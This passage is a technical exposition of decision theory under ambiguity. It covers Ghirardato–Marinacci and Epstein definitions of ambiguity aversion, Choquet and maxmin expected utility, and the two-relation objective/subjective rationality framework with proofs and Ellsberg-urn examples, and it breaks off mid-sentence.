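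Ghirardato and Marinacci treat only constant acts as obviously unambiguous and only SEU maximisers as obviously ambiguity neutral. Of two people with the same utility, the second is more ambiguity averse if they prefer a constant act to f whenever the first does. A person is ambiguity averse if they are more averse than some SEU maximiser. A CEU maximiser is more averse than an SEU maximiser with the same utility u and probability p if and only if ∫ u(f) dp ≥ ∫ u(f) dv for every act f. For bets, this inequality means that p is in the core. Conversely, every p in the core satisfies it for all acts, by the half of the core formula that doesn't require convexity. A CEU maximiser is therefore ambiguity averse exactly when the core of v is not empty.

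A convex capacity always has a nonempty core, but a capacity with a nonempty core need not be convex. The non-convex capacity in the table has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in its core, so a person with that capacity counts as uncertainty averse. The person who values yellow and green at 1/2 each does not count as uncertainty averse, because a probability in the core would have to give three disjoint events at least 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, which sum to more than 1.

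Epstein's convex capacity also counts as averse on this definition. Ghirardato and Marinacci defend this classification by asking which events the person treats as unambiguous. For an averse person, these are the events with v(E) + v(Eᶜ) = 1. In Epstein's example v(R) + v(Y∪G) is only 5/12, so the person distrusts even the bet on red, and it is not clear that choosing yellow shows a liking for ambiguity. If this sum were 1, an averse person could not reverse Ellsberg's choices, because any p in the core would have p(R) = v(R) and p(Y∪G) = v(Y∪G). Preferring "red or yellow" to "yellow or green" would then require p(R) > p(G), while preferring green to red would require p(G) ≥ v(G) > v(R) = p(R).

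Epstein instead has the modeller list the unambiguous events in advance. For Ellsberg's urn, these are red and "yellow or green", along with the sure and impossible events. One person is more averse than another if they prefer an unambiguous act to any other act whenever the second person does. The neutral people are those who are *probabilistically sophisticated*: they assign a probability to every event and care only about the resulting chances of each outcome, but need not maximise expected utility. For bets, aversion implies that there is a probability m such that

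if m(A) ≥ m(E), then v(A) ≥ v(E), for every unambiguous event A and every event E,

and likewise with strict inequalities. Ellsberg's usual choices pass this test with m = 1/3 for each colour. The reverse choices fail. If v(Y∪G) < v(R∪Y), then m(Y∪G) < m(R∪Y), so m(G) < m(R), and the person would have to prefer red to green.

Epstein's wider class of neutral people separates aversion to ambiguity from odd attitudes to known probabilities. Suppose one person values every event at the square of its probability P, and another values it at the square root. Wakker shows that, when P has no atoms, a capacity g(P) is convex exactly when g is, so the first person's capacity is convex and the second's is not. Both capacities rank events as P does, and Epstein classes both people as neutral. When there are enough unambiguous events, whether a CEU maximiser is averse in Epstein's sense depends only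 on how the capacity ranks events, whereas convexity depends on its values.

The two definitions classify a person differently if they value a bet on either colour at 1/4 for an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Under Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition, this person is averse. Under Epstein's, they are neutral if only the sure and impossible events are listed as unambiguous, because their choices fit a probability of 1/2 for each colour and a general dislike of chance.

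| Capacity | Schmeidler's axiom | Ghirardato and Marinacci | Epstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running capacity | averse | averse | averse |
| Epstein's convex capacity | averse | averse | not averse |
| The non-convex capacity | not averse | averse | averse |
| Two colours at 1/4 each | averse | averse | neutral |

A roulette wheel would settle the two-colour case. Suppose a person likes betting on some result of the wheel exactly as much as on red. If they also like betting on its complement as much as on black, they treat the urn like the wheel, and their caution is a response to chance in general. If they don't, some of their caution comes from ambiguity. Ghirardato and Marinacci grant that their own definition cannot make this distinction and suggest that some readers may prefer to call what it measures "chance aversion". They object that Epstein's definition needs a rich supply of unambiguous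 events, which many problems, including Ellsberg's, do not provide. Without that supply, almost any CEU maximiser can count as neutral under his definition. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, later proposed a way to derive the unambiguous events from the preference itself.

The Anscombe–Aumann setting includes the wheel, and a CEU maximiser evaluates bets on it by expected utility. Someone who values each colour at 1/4 treats a bet on either colour like a bet with a known 1/4 chance of winning, even though the chances of the two colours must sum to one, so their caution concerns the urn. Epstein therefore did not object to Schmeidler's definition within that setting. He objected to interpreting convexity as uncertainty aversion when an analyst observes only choices between acts without lotteries.

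The remaining case is the non-convex capacity, for which the wheel makes no difference. If yellow and green are equally common, a bet on yellow wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on "red or yellow" with probability 2/3. The person values them at 7/24 and 1/2, so they deduct 1/24 from the first and 1/6 from the second. Given v(R) = 1/3, v(Y∪G) = 2/3 and equal treatment of yellow and green, Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition requires only that neither deduction be negative. Convexity also requires the two to be equal. Applied to R and Y, it makes the second no larger than the first, and applied to R∪Y and Y∪G, it makes the first no larger than the second. Equal deductions are reasonable, because both bets depend on the same unknown number of yellow balls. But a person who deducts something from each bet dislikes ambiguity in both, even if the amounts differ. Ghirardato and Marinacci are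 therefore right that convexity requires consistency as well as aversion, and a CEU maximiser can fail Schmeidler's axiom without ever preferring unknown odds.

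## Two preference relations, one set of priors: the 2010 framework

In both CEU and maxmin expected utility, one complete preference ranks every pair of acts. That preference doesn't distinguish the rankings a person could defend from those they settled on only because they had to choose. Gilboa and colleagues separate the two kinds of ranking by starting from a pair of preference relations. In their 2008 draft, they have in mind someone like an official who must set environmental policy and works out with advisers what to prefer. At first the official can justify only some comparisons, but eventually has to decide.

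### Objective and subjective rationality

Choosing f over g is *objectively rational*, written f ≿* g, if the person can convince others that f is at least as good as g. It is *subjectively rational*, written f ≿^ g, if nobody can convince the person that the choice is wrong.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest reading "being able to convince" as "having a proof". A proof starts from facts that everyone accepts, such as statistical findings, and uses logic and the axioms of decision theory as rules of inference. The relation ≿* then contains every weak preference that the person can prove. Subjective rationality requires only that the person's preferences not lead to a contradiction, so we can judge it only by considering all of ≿^. "Objective" here means only that reasonable people agree, and Gilboa and colleagues concede that "intersubjective" would be more precise.

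The draft compares the two relations to criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and if neither guilt nor innocence is proven, it acquits by default. A civil court has no obvious default and has to find for one side, often on weaker grounds.

This difference explains why the two relations satisfy different axioms. The relation ≿^ must be complete because the person will eventually choose, whereas ≿* may be incomplete because someone who lacks information about the states may have no convincing argument for either of two acts.

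Independence is more plausible for ≿* than for ≿^. Someone who can prove that f is at least as good as g can add the usual argument for independence, and so prove that mixing f with a third act h is no worse than mixing g with h in the same proportions. The draft also argues the converse, that if there are good reasons to prefer a small step from h towards f over the same step towards g, there are good reasons to prefer f to g.

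A person who knows nothing about the two states cannot prove that either of the earlier acts f and g, with utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), is better, so by symmetry the person treats them as equally good under ≿^. The person still prefers the half-and-half mixture of g with f, which gives ½ for sure, to f mixed with itself, which is just f. This violates independence, which requires equally good acts to stay equally good when mixed in the same proportion with the same third act. If an adviser objects, the person can reply that the indifference was only a default, too weak a basis for further conclusions. That reply is not available when the third act is constant, because a constant act hedges neither f nor g, so ≿^ still satisfies C-independence.

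Gilboa and colleagues offer these axioms only as a suggestion. Which arguments convince people is an empirical question, and someone who finds even C-independence unconvincing can violate it and still be subjectively rational.

### The axioms

Both relations satisfy four basic conditions, in which ≿ stands for either of them.

- Preorder: ≿ is transitive, and f ≿ f for every act f.
- Monotonicity: if f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g.
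- Archimedean continuity: for all acts f, g and h, the set of weights λ in [0, 1] with λf + (1−λ)g ≿ h is closed, and so is the set with h ≿ λf + (1−λ)g.
- Nontriviality: f ≻ g for at least one pair of acts.

The objective relation satisfies two more.

- C-completeness: if f and g are constant acts, then f ≿* g or g ≿* f.
- Independence: mixing two acts with any third act, in the same proportions, never changes how ≿* ranks them.

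The subjective relation satisfies a different pair.

- Completeness: f ≿^ g or g ≿^ f, for all acts f and g.
- C-independence: the same condition for ≿^, but only when the third act is constant.

Transitivity has a different justification for each relation. For ≿*, a proof that f is at least as good as g and a proof that g is at least as good as h together prove that f is at least as good as h. Subjective preferences may be nearly arbitrary, so there may be no proofs to combine. Their transitivity is justified instead because a person would be embarrassed if someone pointed out a cycle in their strict preferences.

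C-completeness ensures that ≿* leaves two acts unranked only because of uncertainty about the states. It excludes people who don't know their own tastes, such as the diner in the draft who knows a restaurant well but still cannot decide between steak and lobster.

### What each relation looks like on its own

Theorem 1 concerns the objective relation. ≿* satisfies the basic conditions, C-completeness and independence exactly when there are a nonempty, closed and convex set C* of probabilities and a nonconstant utility u* such that

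f ≿* g if and only if ∫ u*(f) dp ≥ ∫ u*(g) dp for every p in C*.

The set C* is unique, and u* is unique up to scale and origin. This representation is the *unanimity rule*, which Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 in a model with finitely many states and strict preference as the basic relation.

The relation need not rank every pair of acts, so the proof can't assign each act a number, as the proof for CEU does. It works with differences between the acts' utility profiles. The axioms give a vNM utility u* on constant acts, and monotonicity lets us compare utility profiles instead of acts. By independence, a profile φ is at least as good as ψ exactly when φ − ψ is at least as good as 0. The set D of profiles at least as good as 0 therefore determines the whole relation.

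Independence makes D a convex cone, so sums and positive multiples of profiles in D are also in D. Monotonicity puts every nonnegative profile in D, and together with continuity it makes D closed. A closed convex cone is the set of profiles that satisfy linear inequalities of the form ∫ φ dm ≥ 0. Since every nonnegative profile satisfies these inequalities, each m is nonnegative, and we can rescale it to a probability. These probabilities generate C*, and nontriviality guarantees that there is at least one.

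The strict preference f ≻* g requires only that every prior give f at least as high an expected utility as g, and that at least one prior give it a higher one. Suppose an urn may contain yellow balls but may also contain none. A bet on yellow is then strictly better than nothing under ≻*, because the person can prove that it is at least as good as nothing and cannot prove the reverse. But the person cannot prove that the bet is worth more than nothing.

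Theorem 2 is Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 result. The relation ≿^ satisfies the basic conditions plus completeness, C-independence and uncertainty aversion if and only if a utility u and a nonempty, closed and convex set C of priors represent it by the maxmin formula. In the 2010 version, uncertainty aversion covers only half-and-half mixtures.

Nothing so far connects the two relations. The sets C* and C might have no prior in common, and the two utilities might rank lotteries differently.

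### Consistency and Caution

Two more axioms make the connection.

- Consistency: if f ≿* g, then f ≿^ g.
- Caution: if f is a constant act and g ≿* f does not hold, then f ≿^ g.

Consistency requires the person's choices to respect what they can prove. Caution requires the person to find a constant act at least as good as an uncertain one, unless they can prove that the uncertain act is at least as good.

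Online calculators put the risk of heart disease for John, the smoker considering insurance, between 25% and 53%. Let C* contain every probability in that range, and suppose that going without insurance gives him utility 100 if he stays healthy and 0 if he falls ill. The expected utility of going without is then between 47 and 75. A policy that compensates him fully is a constant act. If it gives him utility 80 in both states, he can prove that buying is better, and if it gives him 40, he can prove that declining is better. Consistency requires him to choose accordingly. If it gives him 60, he can prove neither, and by Caution he buys.

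Theorem 3 states what the two axioms achieve together. Suppose ≿* satisfies the basic conditions, C-completeness and independence, and ≿^ satisfies the basic conditions, completeness and C-independence. Then Consistency and Caution hold exactly when a single set C and a single utility u represent both relations:

f ≿* g if and only if ∫ u(f) dp ≥ ∫ u(g) dp for every p in C,

f ≿^ g if and only if min { ∫ u(f) dp : p ∈ C } ≥ min { ∫ u(g) dp : p ∈ C }.

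The set C is nonempty, closed, convex and unique, and the utility function u is nonconstant and unique up to scale and origin. The assumptions do not include uncertainty aversion, but they imply that ≿^ satisfies it.

### Ellsberg's bets under the two relations

For Ellsberg's urn, let C be the set of probabilities p with p(R) = 1/3 and p(Y) between 1/6 and 1/2. This is the core of the capacity used in the earlier examples. Each bet has utility 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

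| Bet | Expected utility at p(Y) = 1/6 | Expected utility at p(Y) = 1/2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| r: red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y: yellow | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| rg: red or green | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| yg: yellow or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The objective relation ≿* does not rank r and y, because r is better under some priors and y under others. It does not rank rg and yg either, because the first bet's expected utility minus the second's is 1/3 − p(Y) in both pairs. The relation therefore treats the two pairs alike, as independence requires.

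The subjective relation ≿^ ranks r above y, with values 1/3 and 1/6, and yg above rg, with values 2/3 and 1/2. These are the usual Ellsberg choices. They violate independence, but only in comparisons where the person has no proof either way. The objective relation ≿* ranks the other four pairs, and ≿^ agrees with it on all of them. For example, rg is objectively at least as good as y because their difference, 1 − 2p(Y), is nonnegative for every prior in C.

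We can also derive the preference for red directly from the axioms. Every prior gives r an expected utility of 1/3, so r is as good as a sure 1/3 under ≿*, and by Consistency under ≿^ too. Some priors give y, the bet on yellow, an expected utility of only 1/6, so y is not at least as good as a sure 0.3 under ≿*. By Caution, the sure 0.3 is then at least as good as y under ≿^. A sure 1/3 is better than a sure 0.3, so r ≻^ y.

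Under the assumptions of Theorem 3, an observer who sees only ≿^ can still work out ≿*. As the draft notes, f ≿* g holds exactly when

λf + (1−λ)h ≿^ λg + (1−λ)h for every act h and every λ in [0, 1].

Mixing r half and half with a bet on green gives an act whose lowest expected utility is 1/4. Mixing y with the same bet gives 1/3, so r's advantage over y disappears. The observer can conclude that the person had no proof that red was the better bet.

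### Proving Theorem 3

The two formulas imply the axioms. If every prior gives f at least as high an expected utility as g, then f's lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's, so Consistency holds. If f is constant and g ≿* f fails, then some prior gives g a lower expected utility than f. The lowest expected utility of g is therefore also below the utility of f, so Caution holds.

For the other direction, Theorem 1 gives a utility u* and a set C* for ≿*. Theorem 2 does not apply to ≿^, because we have not assumed uncertainty aversion. The other axioms still give a vNM utility u and a functional I on utility profiles, with f ≿^ g exactly when I(u(f)) ≥ I(u(g)). I is monotone, and C-independence implies that I(aφ + c) = aI(φ) + c for every a ≥ 0 and constant c.

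By Consistency, if u*(p) ≥ u*(q) for two lotteries p and q, then u(p) ≥ u(q). Since u* and u are nonconstant vNM utilities, this implies that one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so we can take u* = u.

The next step uses a relation from *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002). Under this relation, f ≿′ g if λf + (1−λ)h ≿^ λg + (1−λ)h for every act h and every λ in [0, 1], so no mixture with a third act can reverse the preference for f. Ghirardato and colleagues call this *unambiguous preference* and prove that it has a unanimity representation with the utility u and some closed convex set of priors C. They derive C from a single preference, whether or not the person dislikes uncertainty.

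The relation ≿′ is the largest part of ≿^ that satisfies independence. Any part of ≿^ that satisfies independence and ranks f above g also ranks every mixture of f with a third act above the same mixture of g. These rankings all belong to ≿^, so f ≿′ g by definition.

*Consistency gives C ⊆ C\*.* By consistency, ≿* is contained in ≿^. Since ≿* also satisfies independence, f ≿* g implies f ≿′ g. Suppose some prior q in C were not in C*. Since C* is closed and convex, a separation theorem gives a profile φ whose expected value under q is below m, its lowest expected value over C*. We can scale φ so that it is the profile of an act. That act is objectively at least as good as a sure m, but not unambiguously so, because its expected value under q is below m. This contradicts the implication from ≿* to ≿′, so every prior in C is in C*.

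*Caution gives C\* ⊆ C.* Suppose I(u(g)) were greater than the lowest expected utility of g over C*. We could then choose a constant act Q with a utility strictly between the two. Some prior in C* gives g a lower expected utility than Q, so g ≿* Q fails, and Caution requires Q ≿^ g. But I(u(g)) is greater than the utility of Q, so g ≻^ Q, a contradiction. For example, if C* is the set we used for Ellsberg's urn and the person valued the bet on yellow at 1/4, they would choose it over a sure 0.2 without being able to prove that it was at least as good.

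So I is at most the minimum over C*. It is also at least the minimum over C, because every act is unambiguously at least as good as a sure utility equal to its lowest expected utility over C. For every act f, this gives

min over C ≤ I(u(f)) ≤ min over C* ≤ min over C,

where each minimum is of the expected utility of f. The last inequality holds because C is contained in C*, and a minimum over fewer priors cannot be lower. All four quantities are therefore equal. By the same separation argument as before, two closed convex sets that give every act the same lowest expected utility must be the same set, so C = C*. The equalities also show that I is the maxmin formula, from which uncertainty aversion follows.

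Of the theorem's assumptions, only Caution introduces a dislike of uncertainty. Someone who ranks acts by their *highest* expected utility over C* satisfies all the others, including Consistency, but generally likes uncertainty.

### A shorter list of axioms

The same result needs fewer assumptions about ≿^ if we strengthen Caution slightly.

- Default to Certainty: if f is a constant act and g ≿* f does not hold, then f ≻^ g.

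Caution allows indifference in this case, while Default to Certainty requires a strict preference for the constant act. Theorem 4 keeps the same assumptions about ≿* and requires ≿^ only to be a complete preorder that satisfies Archimedean continuity. If Consistency and Default to Certainty also hold, one set of priors and one utility represent both relations as in Theorem 3, and the converse also holds. The theorem does not assume monotonicity or any form of independence for ≿^.

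Its proof uses certainty equivalents.

1. The two relations agree on constant acts. Consistency carries over weak preferences. If P ≻* Q for two lotteries, then Q ≿* P fails, and Default to Certainty gives P ≻^ Q.
2. It follows that ≿^ is monotone. If f is at least as good as g in every state, both relations agree on this, so f ≿* g by the monotonicity of ≿*, and f ≿^ g by Consistency.
3. Monotonicity, completeness and continuity give each act f a certainty equivalent, a lottery R with R ∼^ f.
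4. f ≿* R must hold, because otherwise Default to Certainty would give R ≻^ f. So every prior gives f an expected utility of at least u(R), and u(R) is at most f's lowest expected utility.
5. Suppose u(R) were below that lowest value. Let M be a constant act whose utility equals the lowest value. Then f ≿* M, and Consistency gives f ≿^ M. But M ≻^ R, so f ≻^ R, which contradicts f ∼^ R.

The utility of each act's certainty equivalent therefore equals the act's lowest expected utility over C, so ≿^ ranks acts by the maxmin formula.

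Caution would not be enough here. A person could compute each act's lowest expected utility and treat every negative result as zero. Their preference would be complete, transitive, continuous and monotone, and it would satisfy Consistency and Caution. But they would be indifferent between a sure −1 and a sure −2, although the first is objectively better. C-independence rules out this preference in Theorem 3, and Default to Certainty rules it out in Theorem 4.

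Theorem 4 also describes one way maxmin behaviour could arise. A person may start with only the preferences they can justify. If they complete these by choosing the certain option whenever they have no proof that the uncertain one is at least as good, they follow the maxmin rule for all acts.

### Is Caution too extreme?

Gilboa and colleagues themselves call Caution "quite extreme in its aversion to uncertainty". In their example, the person knows nothing about the states, so C contains every probability. Act f has utility 0 in every state. Act g has utility 1 in every state except one, where its utility is slightly negative. If that negative value is −0.01, g has the higher expected utility unless the exceptional state has a probability above 99%. Under Caution, the person must still choose f, because some priors in C put the probability that high.

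Ghirardato and colleagues make the word "extreme" precise. They show that any preference satisfying the maxmin axioms, apart from uncertainty aversion, values each act between its lowest and highest expected utility over the set of priors that represents the preference's unambiguous part. The weight on the lowest expected utility measures the person's aversion to ambiguity, and it can differ between acts. The maxmin rule always gives the lowest expected utility a weight of one, so it is the most ambiguity-averse preference possible with a given set of priors.

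One defence of maxmin is that its set of priors, C, need not contain everything the evidence allows. In the 1989 theorem, C only describes the person's choices, so a moderately cautious person can have a small C. In the 2010 framework, however, C also determines what the person can prove. In the example with p(Y) between 1/6 and 1/2, the person claims to have a proof that a bet on yellow is better than a known 10% chance of the same prize, even though Ellsberg's description of the urn allows for no yellow balls at all. If C contained every composition that the description allows, the bet on yellow would be worth 0.

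Gilboa and colleagues reply that what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. This allows a smaller set of priors, but only if the person can convince others to leave out the same ones. For the urn, an appeal to symmetry might persuade some people that extreme compositions are unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the share of yellow balls is at least 1/6.

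Caution also has a different logical form from the other axioms. The draft treats axioms as rules for deriving new preferences from established ones, but Caution starts from the absence of a proof, so the person and their advisers can apply it only once they have run out of arguments. The draft accepts that such discussions end this way. It treats Caution as a policy for dealing with ignorance, and someone who adopts a different policy need not be making a mistake.

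The most direct alternative is to drop Caution and keep Consistency. If we then assume uncertainty aversion directly, ≿^ follows the maxmin rule with a set C that may be smaller than C*. In Ellsberg's urn, C* could contain every composition the description allows, while C contains only those with p(Y) between 1/6 and 1/2. The person would still prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, and would value the bet on yellow at 1/6 without claiming to have a proof that it is worth that much. Building on the 2010 paper, Igor Kopylov proposed one way to arrive at such a subset, based on the idea that people may prefer to defer a choice.

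Gilboa and colleagues also consider imposing full independence on ≿^. Together with Consistency, this means that the person picks a single prior from C* and maximises expected utility under it. Such a person chooses as a Bayesian would but does not claim that anyone else should share their prior. Their choices can't show Ellsberg's pattern, and they have to pick one prior from C* without being able to justify it over the others.

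Other possibilities in the draft are to weigh the priors by second-order probabilities or to replace C-independence with a weaker axiom. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, generalises the framework to a person who considers several ways of completing ≿* and whose attitude towards them determines the final ranking. Gilboa and colleagues are willing to replace Caution or any axiom on either relation alone, but they regard Consistency as almost part of the definition of the two relations. Without it, ≿* and ≿^ might not describe the same person.

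## How Choquet expected utility fits the two-relation framework

The 2010 theorems contain no capacities, so they leave open when the subjective relation ≿^ is a Choquet preference. Schmeidler's theorem supplies the missing part. Keep the assumptions of Theorem 3, under which a single set of priors C represents both relations, but require ≿^ to satisfy comonotonic independence instead of C-independence. These assumptions hold exactly when there are a nonconstant utility u and a convex capacity v with

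f ≿* g if and only if ∫ u(f) dp ≥ ∫ u(g) dp for every p in core(v),

f ≿^ g if and only if ∫ u(f) dv ≥ ∫ u(g) dv.

The capacity is unique, and u is unique up to scale and origin.

This follows from results already proved. Given the other axioms, comonotonic independence implies C-independence, so Theorem 3 applies and ≿^ is a maxmin preference with the set C. The relation ≿^ also satisfies Schmeidler's five axioms, so it is a CEU preference with some capacity v. A preference that is both maxmin and CEU has a convex capacity whose core is its set of priors, so v is convex and C = core(v). Conversely, if v is convex, the two formulas satisfy Theorem 3's axioms, and every Choquet integral satisfies comonotonic independence.

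The capacity v(E) is the lowest probability that any prior in C assigns to E. The person can therefore prove that a bet on E is at least as good as a known chance v(E) of the same prize, but not a higher one. If v(Y) = 1/6 in Ellsberg's urn, the person can prove that a bet on yellow is at least as good as a bet on 15 marked balls out of 90, but cannot prove this for 16.

With two states, every closed interval of probabilities is the core of a convex capacity. John, whose risk of heart disease lies between 25% and 53%, is therefore a Choquet maximiser with v(ill) = 0.25 and v(healthy) = 0.47. With more states, C may not be the core of a convex capacity. Since C and u already determine ≿^ in Theorem 3, comonotonic independence only restricts C and adds nothing about the person's attitude to uncertainty. It requires that, for any two comonotonic profiles, some prior in C minimises the expected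 values of both. Otherwise the sum of the two profiles would be worth more than the sum of their separate values.

Zhang's urn of 100 balls, in which red and blue total 50, as do green and blue, violates this condition. The bets on "blue" and on "blue, red or green" are comonotonic, because one event contains the other. The first bet is worth 0, because its worst composition has no blue balls, and the second is worth ½, because its worst composition has 50 blue and 50 white. But their half-and-half mixture wins with a chance of ½ whatever the composition. Someone who accepts all the possible compositions and satisfies Consistency and Caution therefore cannot be a Choquet maximiser here.

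### Why Caution excludes non-convex capacities

We can also derive convexity directly from the two connecting axioms. Suppose ≿^ is a CEU preference with capacity v, and let C* be the set of priors for ≿*.

1. A bet on E is worth v(E), so the person strictly prefers it to any lower sure utility x. Caution allows this only if they can prove that the bet is at least as good as x. Every prior in C* must therefore give E a probability of at least v(E), and likewise for F.
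2. Every prior satisfies p(E) + p(F) = p(E∪F) + p(E∩F). So the half-and-half mixture of the two bets has an expected utility of at least ½v(E) + ½v(F) under every prior in C*.
3. By Consistency, the person must value the mixture at least that highly. Its Choquet integral is ½v(E∪F) + ½v(E∩F), so v is convex.

Someone who values yellow and green at ½ each, and "yellow or green" at 2/3, fails at the last step. Caution would require them to have proof that each colour has a probability of at least ½. An equal mixture of the two bets would then be provably worth at least ½, but they value it at 1/3.

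Caution also excludes some people who dislike uncertainty, such as someone with Ghirardato and Marinacci's non-convex capacity, which assigns 8/24 to red, 7/24 to yellow and 12/24 to "red or yellow". Under Caution, the first two values would require proof that red has a probability of at least 8/24 and yellow at least 7/24, and therefore that "red or yellow" has a probability of at least 15/24. But this person values a bet on "red or yellow" at only 12/24.

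### What remains without Caution

If we drop Caution, ≿^ can be a CEU preference with a non-convex capacity. To see what Consistency then requires, we can use unambiguous preference, ≿′, which keeps only the rankings in ≿^ that no mixture with a third act reverses. Ghirardato and colleagues credit Klaus Nehring with proposing, in a 1996 talk, this relation as a model of perceived ambiguity, and with describing the priors that represent it for CEU with finitely many states and linear utility.

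With finitely many states, the set of priors that represents ≿′ is the *convex hull* of the weight vectors that v produces for the different strict rankings of the states, meaning those vectors and all their weighted averages. Ghirardato and colleagues derive this from a theorem that the priors form a generalised derivative of the functional I at zero. For CEU, a more elementary argument is enough. Let d be the utility profile of f minus that of g.

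- Suppose d has a nonnegative expected value under every weight vector. Mix f and g with any third act, and move in a straight line from the profile of g's mixture to that of f's. The line passes through finitely many rankings of the states. Within each, the Choquet integral changes in proportion to the expected value of d under that ranking's weights, so it never falls. Hence f ≿′ g.
- Suppose d has a negative expected value under some weight vector. Choose a third act that strictly ranks the states in the corresponding order, and give it almost all the weight in both mixtures. Both mixtures then have that ranking, and f's mixture is worth less than g's. So f ≿′ g fails.

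For example, suppose there are two states, with v(1) = 0.6 and v(2) = 0.7. The weights are (0.6, 0.4) when the first state has the better outcome and (0.3, 0.7) when the second does. The priors for ≿′ therefore give the first state any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The core of v is empty because probabilities of at least 0.6 and 0.7 would sum to more than 1. A person with this capacity values each act at its highest expected utility over the priors, rather than its lowest.

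Consistency requires C* to contain all the priors for ≿′, as the first half of the argument for C = C* in Theorem 3 showed. Conversely, if C* contains these priors and the two relations share a utility, then ≿* is part of ≿′, and hence of ≿^. So to check Consistency for a CEU maximiser, we only need to check that C* contains every weight vector. In the example, the evidence must leave open every probability of the first state from 0.3 to 0.6. The most the person can then prove is that a bet on that state is worth at least 0.3, but they value it at 0.6, which violates Caution.

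Ghirardato and colleagues show that the core always lies inside this set of priors, and that the two are equal exactly when the functional is concave, which for CEU means that v is convex. In that case, Consistency requires C* to contain the core, and Caution rules out priors outside it.

### A known fact about Ellsberg's urn

The weight vectors also help settle a question about Ghirardato and Marinacci's non-convex capacity. A decision maker with this capacity violates Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom, even though they lower their valuation of every bet with unknown odds. The weights below are for three rankings, and swapping yellow and green gives the weights for the other three.

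| Ranking, best first | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, yellow, green | 8/24 | 4/24 | 12/24 |
| Yellow, red, green | 5/24 | 7/24 | 12/24 |
| Yellow, green, red | 8/24 | 7/24 | 9/24 |

One of these rankings gives red a weight of only 5/24, although 30 of the 90 balls are known to be red. If the person accepts this as a proven fact, every prior in C* gives red exactly 1/3, so C* cannot contain the second vector. The person then violates Consistency, even though we have not assumed Caution.

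The violation appears when we mix bets. The known fact makes a bet on red objectively as good as a sure 1/3. By independence, the two should remain equally good when we mix each half and half with a bet on yellow. But this person values the mixture with the bet on red at ½·v(R∪Y) = 0.25 and the mixture with the sure 1/3 at 1/6 + ½·v(Y) = 0.3125.

Under Ghirardato and Marinacci's earlier criterion, red is unambiguous for this person because v(R) + v(Y∪G) = 1. The later paper by Ghirardato and colleagues uses a stricter criterion, which red fails, that all the priors for ≿′ must assign the event the same probability.

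Consistency requires red to have a weight of 1/3 in every ranking, so v(R) = 1/3, v(Y∪G) = 2/3, v(R∪Y) = v(Y) + 1/3 and v(R∪G) = v(G) + 1/3. Anyone who values a bet on yellow at 1/24 less than 1/3 must therefore value a bet on "red or yellow" at 1/24 less than 2/3. These equal deductions follow from the known proportion of red balls in the urn, although they had looked like an extra requirement of convexity for people who dislike ambiguity.

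Under these conditions, v is convex exactly when v(Y) + v(G) ≤ 2/3. If the sum is larger, the person gives at least one of the unknown colours more weight than red. Epstein's convex capacity, which gives red only 1/12, also violates Consistency. So neither capacity is a good objection to Schmeidler's axiom for someone who uses everything they know about this urn. Both could still describe people in problems where no such proportion is known.

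### Other ways of completing the objective relation

One could try to weaken Caution instead of dropping it. *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2016) proposes *weak caution*, which requires that for every constant act x there is a constant act y, at least as good as x, such that y ≿^ f for every act f that is not objectively at least as good as x. Caution is the special case where y = x. Under weak caution, the person may choose an uncertain act over x even when it is not objectively at least as good as x, but they cannot rank any such act above y.

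Cerreia-Vioglio keeps the 2010 assumptions about ≿* and Consistency, and assumes that there are arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad constant acts. For ≿^, he assumes the basic conditions, completeness, uncertainty aversion, and independence for constant acts only. Together with weak caution, these assumptions hold exactly when ≿* follows the unanimity rule with some set C and ≿^ ranks acts by

V(f) = min { G(∫ u(f) dp, p) : p ∈ C }.

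The function G(t, p), which rises with expected utility t, describes how much the person discounts each prior p. Maxmin expected utility is the case G(t, p) = t. Another case is G(t, p) = t + c(p), where c(p) is larger for priors that the person takes less seriously.

This allows a person to consider every composition of Ellsberg's urn possible without valuing a bet on yellow at zero. Let C contain all priors with p(R) = 1/3, and let c(p) be half the distance between p(Y) and 1/3. A bet that yields utility 1 on yellow is then worth 1/6, because the minimum occurs at p(Y) = 0, where c(p) is 1/6. But a bet that yields utility 10 on yellow is also worth only 1/6. The person becomes relatively more cautious as the stakes rise, so they violate C-independence and cannot be a CEU maximiser.

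No choice of G avoids this problem. Cerreia-Vioglio proves that if ≿^ satisfies C-independence, weak caution is equivalent to Caution under his other assumptions. For example, under the capacity with v(1) = 0.6 and v(2) = 0.7, an act with utilities (0.5, −0.5) is worth 0.1. Its expected utility is −0.2 when the first state has probability 0.3, so the person cannot prove that it is at least as good as a sure 0. Multiplying both utilities by 1,000 gives an act worth 100 that is still not provably at least as good as 0, and a large enough factor makes the act's worth exceed any limit y. Weak caution therefore admits no more Choquet preferences than Caution does.

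Cerreia-Vioglio also shows that Theorem 3 still holds if ≿^ satisfies independence only for constant acts. Caution and Consistency then produce the maxmin formula without any assumption about mixtures of uncertain acts.

Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, interprets ≿* behaviourally, as *firm preference*. A person firmly prefers f to g if they would choose f now even though they could postpone the choice and learn more. If someone were about to announce the composition of Ellsberg's urn, the person might well postpone choosing between red and yellow, but they would have no reason to postpone choosing between red and "yellow or green".

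His main axiom, Cautious Independence, uses firm preferences to measure hedging. One act is *more secure* than another if, whenever the second is firmly at least as good as a lottery, the first is too. Suppose that for some lottery l, and with all mixtures in the same proportions, mixing f with h is more secure than mixing f with l, while mixing g with h is less secure than mixing g with l. Then h hedges f at least as well as it hedges g. If f ≿^ g as well, the axiom requires the mixture of f and h to be at least as good as the mixture of g and h.

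Together with completeness, Consistency, transitivity, continuity, monotonicity and independence for ≿*, this axiom gives the unanimity rule for ≿* with a set C* and the formula

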